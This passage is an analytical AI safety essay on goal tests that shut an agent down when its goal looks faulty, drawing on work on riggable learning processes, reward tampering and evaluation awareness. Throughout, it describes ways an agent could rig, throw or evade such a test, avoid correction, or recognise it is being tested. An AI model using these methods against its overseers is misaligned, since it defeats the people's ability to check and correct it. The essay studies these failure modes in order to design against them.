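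Now suppose the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor. The child can then choose its career by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable* because the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The term covers influence in either direction, so a goal test that an agent could only throw would also count as riggable.

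Finally, suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other says. The child hears "banker" half the time no matter whom it asks, so it can't change the expected result, and the process is *unriggable*. But the process is still influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the actual result. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child would become certain that banking was right by asking the mother, or that medicine was right by asking the father, though no fact about the family could make both conclusions correct.

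### Fixed odds are not enough

Designers shouldn't be satisfied with an unriggable test, because the agent may still gain by manipulating it even though it can't make a pass any more or less likely. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it will want black to win if it plays white and white to win if it plays black. The agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. It still swaps, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

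Suppose half of all goals are sound and the agent can tamper with a goal test only by reversing its results. If it does, half of all goals still pass, but they are the faulty ones. Someone who monitored only the pass rate would see nothing unusual.

Theorem 4 in their paper makes the two properties sound closer than this. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments always is. In the last version of the career example, the substitute process assigns these reward functions:

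- both parents would say banker: 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- both would say doctor: 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker
- the parents would disagree: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor

A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers the first and third cases equally likely. The average of the reward functions in those two cases is the banker reward function, as before.

This should not reassure designers much. Nobody would choose to reward a child for doing badly at medicine. The original process and its substitute also have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still swap its rewards under the substitute. h has to be equivalent to the fact about the world that the designers had in mind, not just to any fact.

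### Paying to push the result

Riggable processes can also make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows. Asking the mother gives 9 under the banker reward function and 0 under the doctor one. Asking the father gives 10 and 1, respectively. Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor.

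Armstrong and colleagues define a policy as sacrificing reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. They also prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving weighted mixtures, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

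The agent that gave up 1 to rig its test, with V = 10 and s = 4, made this kind of sacrifice. Tampering left it with 9 instead of 10 after a pass and 3 instead of 4 after a fail, but made the higher-value result more likely. The theorem also implies a risk in reusing a test. Giving the agent a new goal or a new shutdown value can amount to a relabelling, so a riggable test that caused no problems with one goal may cause them with the next.

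### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, if designers tell an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If they tell it to maximize whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. To prevent this, they can tell it to maximize the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

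In general, the designers pick a default policy. For each possible environment, the agent works out what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy. The answer depends only on the environment, so what the agent actually does can't change it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual and apply it to their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks later. Giving everyone a wristband earned the robot 99/100 of a point per person, compared with 149/300 for sorting people honestly by their looks.

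To remove the incentive, the designers replace "this customer has a wristband" with "this customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". This default policy would score −1 per person, because the robot loses a point each time it asks for ID, but the robot never has to follow it. It only has to work out who would have a wristband under that policy, which is everyone old enough to drink. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change who is old enough, so the robot goes back to giving them only to people who look old enough. It also has a slight further reason to do so, because staff correct any wrong wristband they find. If they take one back from someone who looked old enough, the robot learns that this person is underage and refuses to serve them.

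The drawback is that the actual wristband no longer controls what the robot does. If a manager took the wristband off an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would keep serving that customer, because the customer would still have had a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method doesn't suit cases where people want the real event to control the agent.

For those cases they offer a causal counterfactual. At the bar, the robot now gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, but only if staff happened to check that customer's ID. It can't influence which customers staff check or how old they are, so it gains nothing at the bar from extra wristbands. It usually can't tell who has been checked, but a checked customer has a wristband only if they are old enough, so the robot does best to serve whoever is wearing one.

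The equivalent for a goal test would be to run a small random share of the tests on equipment the agent can't reach, and to make the agent's utility depend only on those. The agent would act on every result, because any of them might count, and would gain nothing by rigging the other tests. But it would also have no reason to make those other tests accurate, a weakness shared by the earlier design with the hidden die roll.

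### Agents that check too much or too little

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a simulated four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which career is correct. Until then, its reward is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards.

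The researchers trained two kinds of agent by Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The standard agent takes its career from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its correct career is the one she would name. The researchers also used the mother's answer to judge both agents' performance. They repeated each training run 1,000 times.

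| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both doctor | takes the money without asking: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 in truth | takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | asks the father: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 in truth | asks the mother: 5.0 |
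| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | asks the father: 5.2 | asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents can predict the mother's answer. The standard agent still walks over to hear it, because its reward function changes only when it asks. This detour lowers its reward by 0.4.

The second case is more worrying. The standard agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both. As long as it hasn't asked, it values the money at 5, half of the full 10. After subtracting 0.1 for the move, it counts its total as 4.9, but the correct total is -0.1 because the money is worth nothing by the correct standard.

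These are very simple agents in a world of 12 squares, and one can work out their best policies by hand. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds those policies, including the one that avoids the question. It doesn't show how often larger systems would behave this way.

Gillen's rule that only the test may change the agent's belief about h could also lead the agent to avoid the test. Suppose the agent's belief stays at P(h) = 0.7 until it runs the test, but it can tell from a quick look at g that the test would fail. With V = 10 and s = 4, running the test leads to a shutdown worth 4, while skipping it and pursuing g appears to be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent therefore skips the test and pursues g, which it could have known was faulty.

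The counterfactual agent avoids this trap because it treats a confident prediction of the answer as equivalent to the answer itself. For Gillen's agent to behave the same way, its designers would have to make it treat any evidence about what an honest test would show as evidence about h. An agent that predicted a fail would then shut down without running the test.

### What the agent could change before the test

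If "right now" in Gillen's test means the moment the test runs, the agent has some time beforehand in which to change the question:

- **The goal, g.** The agent could replace the stored goal with a tamer one that passes, and afterwards pursue the original.
- **The held-back requirements, q.** It could delete the rule about how many people are in the house.
- **The world model.** It could edit the model so that the neighbours no longer count as people. It could also change the model honestly, by changing the world. If the agent calls the neighbours over before the test, the house is already full when the test starts. A plan that uses their coffee machines adds nobody, so it passes.
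- **The time.** It could wait until the neighbours are on holiday, or test repeatedly and stop at the first pass. If circumstances vary enough to give each attempt an independent 70% chance of passing, five attempts give the agent a 99.8% chance of at least one pass.

An agent can change the world model honestly, by changing the house itself. This is the hardest change to guard against, because the agent tampers with no files and the test result is correct for the house as it then is. Access controls on g and q would not prevent it.

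Designers can rule out all of these methods by fixing the time h refers to. Let h be the statement that if the optimizer had run at noon, with g, q and the world model as they were then, its plan would have satisfied q. If the agent first acts after noon, everything h refers to is already in its past. h is then also a logical fact, because it concerns what a particular program returns for a particular input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning about agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. Such an agent might wish it could tamper with that function, but it can't, because the function was in place before the agent chose its action.

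The agent could still corrupt the stored copies of the noon inputs. But this would change only what it learned about h, not h itself, and would reduce its expected payoff in the earlier example from 8.2 to 7. A fixed date doesn't help if the agent was active before noon and expected the test. Fixing the date also makes the test less relevant as time passes, because a plan that was harmless at noon may be harmful once guests have arrived.

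### How a result should affect the agent's belief

Designers must also specify how a test result bears on h. Everitt and colleagues call a design direct learning if the agent tries to optimize the intended reward function and uses what people tell it only as evidence about that function. They show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent has to interfere with this evidence is to make it more informative. These assumptions include that the evidence affects nothing else the agent cares about and carries no information about how the rest of the world will behave.

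The agent never observes the intended reward function directly, so it can't learn from experience how reliable its evidence is. The designers have to tell it, and the rule they choose may not account for evidence that the agent has tampered with. Suppose P(h) = 0.7 and the agent is considering rigging the test so that the goal always passes. If the agent understands that a rigged pass is uninformative, its belief in h will stay at 0.7. If the designers' rule treats every pass as proof of h, its belief will rise to 1, and rigging the test will make the goal look sound.

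Designers can detect this mistake using a property that Armstrong and colleagues derive. Under an unriggable process, the agent's expected later belief always equals its current belief, whichever action it takes. An unrigged test satisfies this, since it leads to a belief of 1 with probability 0.7 and of 0 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.7. The faulty rule doesn't, because rigging the test moves the average to 1. Neither this check nor monitoring the pass rate would detect an agent that reversed the results of a test with even odds of passing.

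Even a correct rule doesn't limit how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. An agent with a conditional goal might similarly take over other people's computers to run the test more thoroughly, if it valued the answer enough.

### Testing again halfway through

Gillen hopes his agents will eventually check the goal again partway through a task, but a fixed date makes this difficult. If h concerns a calculation on the noon inputs, rerunning the test at 12:03 can only return the noon answer.

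The designers could instead update the condition, so that from three minutes past noon the agent's goal depends on a new test with new inputs. But the agent will have had three minutes to influence those inputs, and it may not want the new test. Suppose the noon test passed, so that under the agent's noon goal, pursuing g is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the later test will fail, that test lowers the agent's expected value from 10 to 8, and the agent would give up as much as 2 to prevent it.

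Everitt and colleagues study this problem in a grid world where an agent is at first wrongly rewarded for collecting rocks. If it walks past its user, its reward is corrected to diamonds. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it would keep its present goal has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected along the way and collects diamonds. A goal-tested agent that plans this way would not interfere with the later test, but it would also do nothing to protect the test from accidents.

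With a policy counterfactual, the later test would be evaluated as if the agent had done nothing between noon and three minutes past. The agent couldn't influence the result, which would still reflect guests who arrived on their own. But the result would not reflect anything the agent had done or discovered by acting, which is what a check halfway through is meant to catch.

A better approach is to keep the noon date but make h about the real world instead of the model. Under this version, h is the claim that the plan made at noon would actually have satisfied q if somebody had carried it out. The agent still can't change whether h is true, but it can keep learning about it. If it phones one neighbour to ask about a coffee machine and six people turn up, it learns that the noon plan would have filled the house, so it should shut down. This version again requires designers to drop the rule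 that only the test counts as evidence, and to specify how each possible observation bears on h.

### Whether a decision can settle a logical fact

Making h a logical fact protects it only if the agent thinks its decisions can't affect logical facts. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory of rational choice under which some decisions can. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. It asks which output would be best, taking into account every place where that function determines what happens.

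In their first example, a woman plays a game against a perfect psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons identically, so both end up with $1,000. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, copies of one function give identical results for logical reasons, not causal ones.

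Putting the copy in the past makes no difference to a functional decision theorist. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds $1,000. The functional decision theorist expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both, so she leaves the open box. If the noon test contains a copy of the agent's own decision procedure, a functional decision theorist might also think that her present choice determines how that test came out.

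Gillen's scheme comes close to this, because the agent and the tested planner both use the optimizer O. But they run it on different inputs, since the agent plans for u and the tested planner for g. Yudkowsky and Soares compare copies of a decision procedure to two calculators computing 6288 + 1048, and calculators given different sums needn't agree. In their formula, the agent considers changing only the procedure's output for its own model of the world and its own observations. On a strict reading, then, the agent can't influence h.

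This protection isn't secure. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, covering every observation it might make. If such an agent treated the instruction to plan for g alone as another possible observation, it would also be choosing the tested planner's output. The theory also requires a map of which logical facts depend on which others, and they say that working out how to construct one is perhaps its largest open problem. Since the two runs share most of their machinery, an agent might conclude that if it shows restraint, the tested planner will too.

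Suppose the agent believes that making coffee in a restrained way would reduce V from 10 to 9.9 but raise P(h) from 0.7 to 0.8. With s = 4, restraint raises the value of an honest test from 8.2 to 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.72, so the agent shows restraint. With s = 16, the agent would rather h were false. If a more reckless plan also reduced V to 9.9 but lowered P(h) to 0.6, the test would be worth 0.6 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.34 instead of 11.8, and the agent would choose to be reckless. The agent's incentives again depend on whether V or s is higher, even though no one has tampered with the test.

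One remedy is to run the test with a different planner. The LessWrong post *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* suggests a way to check whether this would work, which is to ask whether the correlation between the agent's planning and the test's would survive a change to the agent's source code. It survives if the test always calls whatever optimizer the agent uses, but breaks if the test calls a separate program that the designers wrote and froze beforehand. However, a different planner might miss loopholes that the agent would find, so a pass would be weaker evidence that the agent can safely pursue g.

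Another remedy is to build an agent that reasons causally, and so takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect. Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote a critical review of the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, holds that taking both boxes can be rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Designers of a goal test want the agent to treat the prediction as settled.

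This safety may not last, though. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist who could rewrite herself would stop using the theory for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. A test that began before the agent could rewrite itself would therefore remain safe, but later ones might not. Evidential reasoning would be no safer, because an evidential agent would show restraint whenever restraint was a sign that h was true, even if the test contained no copy of the agent.

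### What people give up

Fixing h in advance also prevents people from changing it later. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the humans. Suppose the designers realize at 12:02 that q should have included a rule against waking the baby. If h refers to q as it stood at noon, the new rule doesn't change what the agent wants. If h refers to q as amended, the agent has a stake in whether they amend it, and might hide the baby monitor to keep them from adding the rule.

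The designers could tell the agent to use whatever amendments they would have made if it had done nothing. But if they thought of the baby only because the agent had started grinding beans, the agent would ignore the new rule. Everitt and colleagues note that counterfactual agents may disregard real corrections in this way. An agent that learns directly may also disregard a correction if it wrongly judges it uninformative. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier for people to specify and revise.

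Designers also have to define h in terms that the agent's world model can use. Even in the career example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent", and Armstrong and colleagues say that fully defining many uninfluenceable reward functions could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols get their meaning. With a counterfactual, the agent must also estimate what would have happened under a policy it never followed. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if people's feedback arises from stable causes that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases, although this may require a lot of computation.

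A commenter on Gillen's post suggested having the AI find a plan that would work in an imagined world identical to this one, except that the AI's code there contains no check against the held-back requirements. The commenter then noticed that even this small difference could make a plan act differently in the real world. A plan might involve going to a certain place in the AI's source code, deleting some characters and typing others. In the imagined world this would make the intended edit, but in the real one the same keystrokes could delete part of the check.

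A fixed date also means that correcting a mistake in the definition of h after that date doesn't change the result. Suppose the designers' definition of "people in the house" leaves out anyone standing in the garden. A plan that sends the neighbours there then passes an honest test, even if the designers correct the definition at one minute past noon.

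## When the plan being tested knows about the test

An agent whose goal depends on h has a reason to test honestly, but the planner being tested receives only g, so it has no reason to care whether g is correctly specified. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen warns that a planner with any awareness of its situation will try to produce a plan that passes, because passing improves the chances of achieving g.

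### An incentive that runs one way

The agent could have an incentive to tamper with the test in either direction, depending on whether V or s was higher. The planner can only have an incentive to avoid shutdown. It doesn't have the conditional goal, which s belongs to, so it values a shutdown only by how well the shutdown serves g, and the agent can't make coffee once it has switched itself off.

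Let z be the value of shutting down by the standard of g. If the planner can shift the probability of a pass by d, losing c in value to do so, it gains d(V − z) − c by raising the probability and d(z − V) − c by lowering it. The planner can always do nothing, so V, the value of its best plan, is at least z, and it never gains by throwing the test. With V = 10, z = 0, d = 0.3 and c = 1, the planner gains 2 by rigging the test and loses 4 by throwing it. The incentive to rig disappears only for goals that a switched-off agent achieves about as well as a working one, such as keeping the house quiet.

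The planner's choice of plan depends on what it expects to happen to that plan. If it expects the plan to go ahead unchecked, it returns one that calls in the neighbours, as before, and the test catches the loophole. If it expects the plan to go ahead only if it satisfies q, calling in the neighbours gains it nothing, so it returns a plan that only boils the kettle, and g passes. The agent then continues with its own plan, which may well include the neighbours.

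A planner that understood the whole algorithm would have even more freedom. The agent doesn't carry out the tested plan even after a pass, so the planner would lose nothing by returning a useless one. It could propose making the coffee and leaving it in the kitchen, since the test checks the plan against q, not g.

### Hiding the test from the planner

Gillen's safeguard controls what the world model contains while the tested planner runs. The model should represent the situation as it was when the agent began planning for its conditional goal, so that the planner believes its plan is about to be carried out without a check. The scheme depends on it being easy to run the planner on g without leaking information about the situation to it, which Gillen calls a load-bearing assumption.

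The designers therefore deliberately give the planner a false belief. This doesn't contradict Gillen's statement to Thornley that the agent's beliefs are all true, because the agent knows it is running a test, and the false belief is only in a version of the world model that it uses for one calculation. This is less risky than giving a false belief to an AI that acts on it, but the belief still has to persist when a very capable optimizer reasons from it.

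Gillen defends the assumption by pointing out that agents simulate other agents all the time. Anyone playing an adversarial game has to predict the opponent's moves, and game-playing AIs do this without the simulated opponent becoming aware that it is a simulation. He acknowledges that this may not be trivial in more powerful agents but doesn't expect it to be a major hurdle.

The comparison is fair for planners with narrow world models. A chess program's imaginary opponent works only from a position on a board, which can't reveal whether the game is real. But the tested planner uses a model of a world that contains the agent, the agent's code and the people who wrote q. An AI powerful enough to need this test probably has such a model.

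In Gillen's notation, both planning runs use the same world model, WM, to which the designers have already added h. The definition of h mentions the planner, the held-back requirements and the check, so WM already contains information about the test. Restoring the model to its earlier state doesn't remove h, because h was there from the start. Someone has to remove h during the test, along with anything else in the model that would let the planner reconstruct it.

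### What could leak

Knowing about q is harmless unless the planner also expects the result to matter. A planner that has read every held-back requirement, but expects its plan to go ahead regardless, gains nothing by meeting them. If the planner expects the result to matter and knows q in full, a pass shows only that some plan satisfies both g and q, which is true of most faulty goals as well as sound ones. If it expects the result to matter but knows only that there is a check, it can still guess that people dislike noise and strangers in the house, and return an ordinary plan. Some faulty goals that would otherwise have failed will then pass.

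Earlier tests leave records that supply the missing details. A log might show that the agent shut down on Monday after its planner proposed inviting six people, but carried on when the planner resubmitted the same plan without them. Anyone reading the log could work out the rule about visitors. As the record grows, the planner can infer more of q, so a sealed test may not stay sealed after repeated use.

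The planner might also infer from its own instructions that it is in a test. In the algorithm as Gillen wrote it, only the test asks the optimizer to plan for g alone. If the world model correctly describes the agent as having the conditional goal, that request reveals the test. To prevent this, the designers would have to rewrite the agent's description of itself too, and then every record that contradicts the new description. This leak is the most damaging because a planner that recognises the test can also work out that its plan will never be carried out, and a pass is then almost no evidence of how it would have pursued g.

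Whether a planner can make such an inference depends on how it works. The commenter who suggested planning in an imagined world with no check initially worried that the AI there would start by inspecting its source code to find out which world it was in. The commenter withdrew the worry because the procedure searches for an output that would achieve the goal in that world, rather than predicting what an AI there would do. Gillen can give the same reply if his optimizer is only a search that scores each plan by what the world model predicts. Such a search doesn't reason about why it was started, and designers can control what it takes into account by editing the world model. They have no single place to make such an edit in a system that reasons in words about its task, as language models do.

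### How much a pass is worth

A test that separates two groups well can stop working once the people taking it know what it is. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the same test and the prize, so the first passer-by uses a chatbot to translate the phrase and takes the money.

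Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let f be the probability that a faulty goal passes, and suppose a sound goal always does. Then

P(h | pass) = P(h) / (P(h) + P(not-h) × f)

With P(h) = 0.7 and f = 10%, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 96%. If leaks raise f to 90%, it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.27), or about 72%, hardly more than the 70% before the test.

| Faulty goals that pass (f) | P(h) after a pass | Faulty goals let through per 100 tests |
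|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 3 |
| 50% | 82% | 15 |
| 90% | 72% | 27 |
| 100% | 70% | 30 |

A fail remains conclusive in every row where one can occur, because only faulty goals fail. Leaks just make fails rarer. As f rises from 10% to 90%, the overall pass rate increases from 73% to 97%, which designers could easily mistake for better goal writing.

The agent running the test has a reason to prevent leaks, because leaks reduce what it learns. With V = 10 and s = 4, acting on the result is worth 8.08 to it when f is 10% and 7.12 when f is 90%, so it would give up as much as 0.96 to keep the planner uninformed. But it has to know about the leak. If its designers told it to treat every test as sealed, it will be 96% confident that a goal that passed a leaked test is correct, when it should be 72% confident. The designers could estimate f by testing goals with loopholes they had planted, though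 each trial adds to the record that a later planner might find.

### Reworking the goal until it passes

Designers can spoil the test even if the planner learns nothing about it. After the plan with the neighbours fails, the obvious repair is to add "nobody else enters the house" to g and try again. The new plan will satisfy that requirement because the planner now aims at it, so passing is no longer evidence about whether the designers forgot anything else. Gillen warned about this as training on the validation set.

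*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that held-out data also becomes unreliable when analysts try many predictors on it and report only the best. If ten versions of g share a loophole, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing despite it, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, and any version that passes will be faulty.

Starting again after a fail is much safer than patching, provided that the new attempt isn't influenced by the old result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a case where only 10% of ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one, and a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Discarding each AI that fails and drawing another idea at random until one passes gives a 50% chance that the final AI is aligned. Training the AI to pass probably leaves that chance at 10%,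 because it turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that this isn't the whole calculation. Working towards a test makes the test less informative, but it may also make good candidates more common, and what matters is the product:

odds of h after a pass = odds of h before × (pass rate of sound goals / pass rate of faulty goals)

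The point has some force for a goal test, since a patch that stops the neighbours from coming does improve g. But the improvement would have to be large. A sealed test with f = 10% turns odds of 7 to 3 that the goals are sound into 70 to 3. If patching raises f to 90%, the odds before the test would have to be 21 to 1 to reach the same confidence afterwards, so patching would have to raise the share of sound goals from 70% to about 95%.

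Another objection in the reply is that new attempts are not independent, because the same people write every version. A fail is therefore evidence about them as well as about g. Suppose a team is equally likely to be good, with 95% of its goals sound, or poor, with 45% sound, so that the average is 70%, as before. A single fail makes it about 92% likely that the team is poor and lowers the chance that its next goal is sound to 49%. If that goal passes, the designers should be 91% confident in it rather than 96%, even though nobody has leaked or patched anything.

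### Whether AI models notice tests

Researchers have measured how well current language models recognise tests, but those models had no conditional goals and gained nothing by passing. The results are some evidence about whether a planner would notice a test, but much weaker evidence about what it would do after noticing.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and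 colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound on what the models would notice unasked, because the questions raise the possibility of a test. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Other results are more encouraging for Gillen. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took records of their own staff using a coding assistant, summarised the tasks, and had another AI simulate the user and tools for them. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated session when shown it next to a real one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task gave the models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they could tell it was simulated, often because the stakes were unusually high.

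Souly and colleagues separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, and argue that clues in the task do less harm if real use contains the same tasks. Gillen's test has an advantage with task clues, because the planner gets the same goal that the agent is about to pursue. The surroundings are harder to fake, because the agent's whole world is much larger than a coding session.

Checking the planner's reasoning for mentions of a test looks like an unreliable way to catch a leak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. However, Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unasked 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%.

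Examining a model's internal activity may not reveal whether it recognised a test either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, while at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of the distinction. This is a difference between two sets of prompts, but designers need to know whether the planner noticed the test on a particular run. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

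## Valuing shutdown above success as a safeguard

Changing the shutdown value, s, doesn't affect the tested planner, because the planner only receives g. It does change what the agent running the test wants, and Gillen uses this as a backup safeguard. If the designers specify h badly, the agent may be able to influence h. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* therefore suggests giving the shutdown branch a higher utility (the "escape valve"), so that an agent that interferes with the test will want it to fail.

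The balancing methods are meant to prevent both rigging and throwing, but the escape valve is meant to prevent only rigging. Designers who use the escape valve accept that a badly built agent may throw its test and do no work, because they expect this to do less harm than letting the agent carry on with a faulty goal.

### Four cases

Suppose designers build 100 agents, 70 with a sound goal and 30 with a faulty one. As before, pursuing a sound g is worth V = 10, pursuing a faulty g is worth 0, and shutting down when g is sound is also worth 0. The test is accurate unless the agent interferes, and the agent incurs no penalty for interfering. The designers either specify h properly, which makes it uninfluenceable, or make a mistake that leaves it manipulable.

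| | Shutdown valued low (s = 4) | Shutdown valued high (s = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| h uninfluenceable | 70 agents work, and the 30 with faulty goals shut down | 70 agents work, and the 30 with faulty goals shut down |
| h manipulable | All 100 work, 30 of them on faulty goals | All 100 shut down, 70 of them with sound goals |

If h is uninfluenceable, the high value has no downside for the designers, because shutting down with a sound goal is worth 0 to the agent no matter how large s is.

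If h is manipulable, the agent can decide whether h is true, so it picks whichever branch is worth more. When s, the value of shutdown, is higher than the value of success, the agent shuts down and never makes any coffee, which makes it useless. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, likewise considers agents that seek shutdown unlikely to be of much use. Thorstad, however, drops the usual requirement that agents must not cause shutdown requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. But an agent with a manipulable h and a high s shuts down whether or not there is any danger.

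The designers can't tell which row they are in, since they would have fixed any mistake in h that they knew about. They can still choose s, because the choice matters only in the second row. Let B be what they gain from an agent that works on a sound goal and L what they lose from one that works on a faulty goal. In the second row, the low value gives them 70B − 30L and the high value gives them nothing, so the high value is better if L is more than about 2.3 times B. The escape valve is therefore worth having if the designers would rather run none of these agents than all of them untested, which is likely if a faulty goal could cause a catastrophe.

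The valve does not protect against mistakes that leave the agent unable to reach h. If q misses a loophole, or the tested planner recognises the test, a faulty goal passes without interference from the agent, and the agent then pursues that goal whatever the value of s.

### How high to set the value

The escape valve requires much less precision than balancing, because s only has to be higher than V. Thornley showed that s can't equal the values of both plan A and plan A+, but it can be higher than both. If instant coffee is worth 10 and fresh coffee is worth 18, for example, s could be 20.

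But s also has to be higher than anything a loophole could offer, or the safeguard fails for the kind of goal it was meant to stop. Designers can set s high enough if g has a maximum score, like the goal that counted a cauldron as either full or not. A goal such as making as much coffee as possible has no maximum, so no finite s is sure to be high enough.

An enormous s would cause other problems, even with a properly specified h. Suppose the test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether or not g is sound. With P(h) = 0.7, a pass makes the odds 21 to 1 that g is sound. The agent will then pursue g only if s is less than 21 times V, or 210. With s = 1,000, the 1 in 22 chance that g is faulty makes shutdown worth about 45 after a pass, while pursuing g is worth about 9.5, so the agent shuts down whatever the result.

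A very high s also gives the agent a strong reason to look for flaws in h. With s = 1,000, an honest test is worth 307 to it, while a way to make h false would be worth 1,000. Even a 1% chance of finding one is worth about 7, most of what the agent could get by making the coffee. With s = 16, the same chance is worth about 0.04. Conitzer raises this concern about AIs whose primary goal is to shut down, since they might spend all their time trying to do so. He expects that designers can make it best for such an AI to give up after a short while and get on with its task. For the escape valve, they could do this by setting s only slightly above the maximum score for g.

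### When throwing the test does no harm

An agent can throw the test harmlessly if it can do so at once, inside its own computer, and has no reason to do anything else before it stops. For example, it could add a requirement to q that no plan could meet, and the only consequence would be that the user gets no coffee.

The agent can't always do it that way, because what it has to change depends on the mistake in h. Suppose h depends on the state of the kitchen when the test runs. One of the held-back requirements is that the water boils in the kitchen kettle, so the agent can smash the kettle before the test. Every plan for coffee then fails q. The result is accurate for the kitchen as it now is, h is false, and the agent gets its 16. A more ambitious goal would have requirements about things more valuable than a kettle, so the agent could do more damage.

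Designers might try to prevent this by giving the agent an easier way to stop. Conitzer proposes placing an extremely simple, fast and reliable off switch between two barriers. The inner barrier is weak enough that an AI with any worrying capability will get past it and reach the switch, and the outer barrier is as strong as possible. The equivalent for a goal test would be a command that makes the test report a fail.

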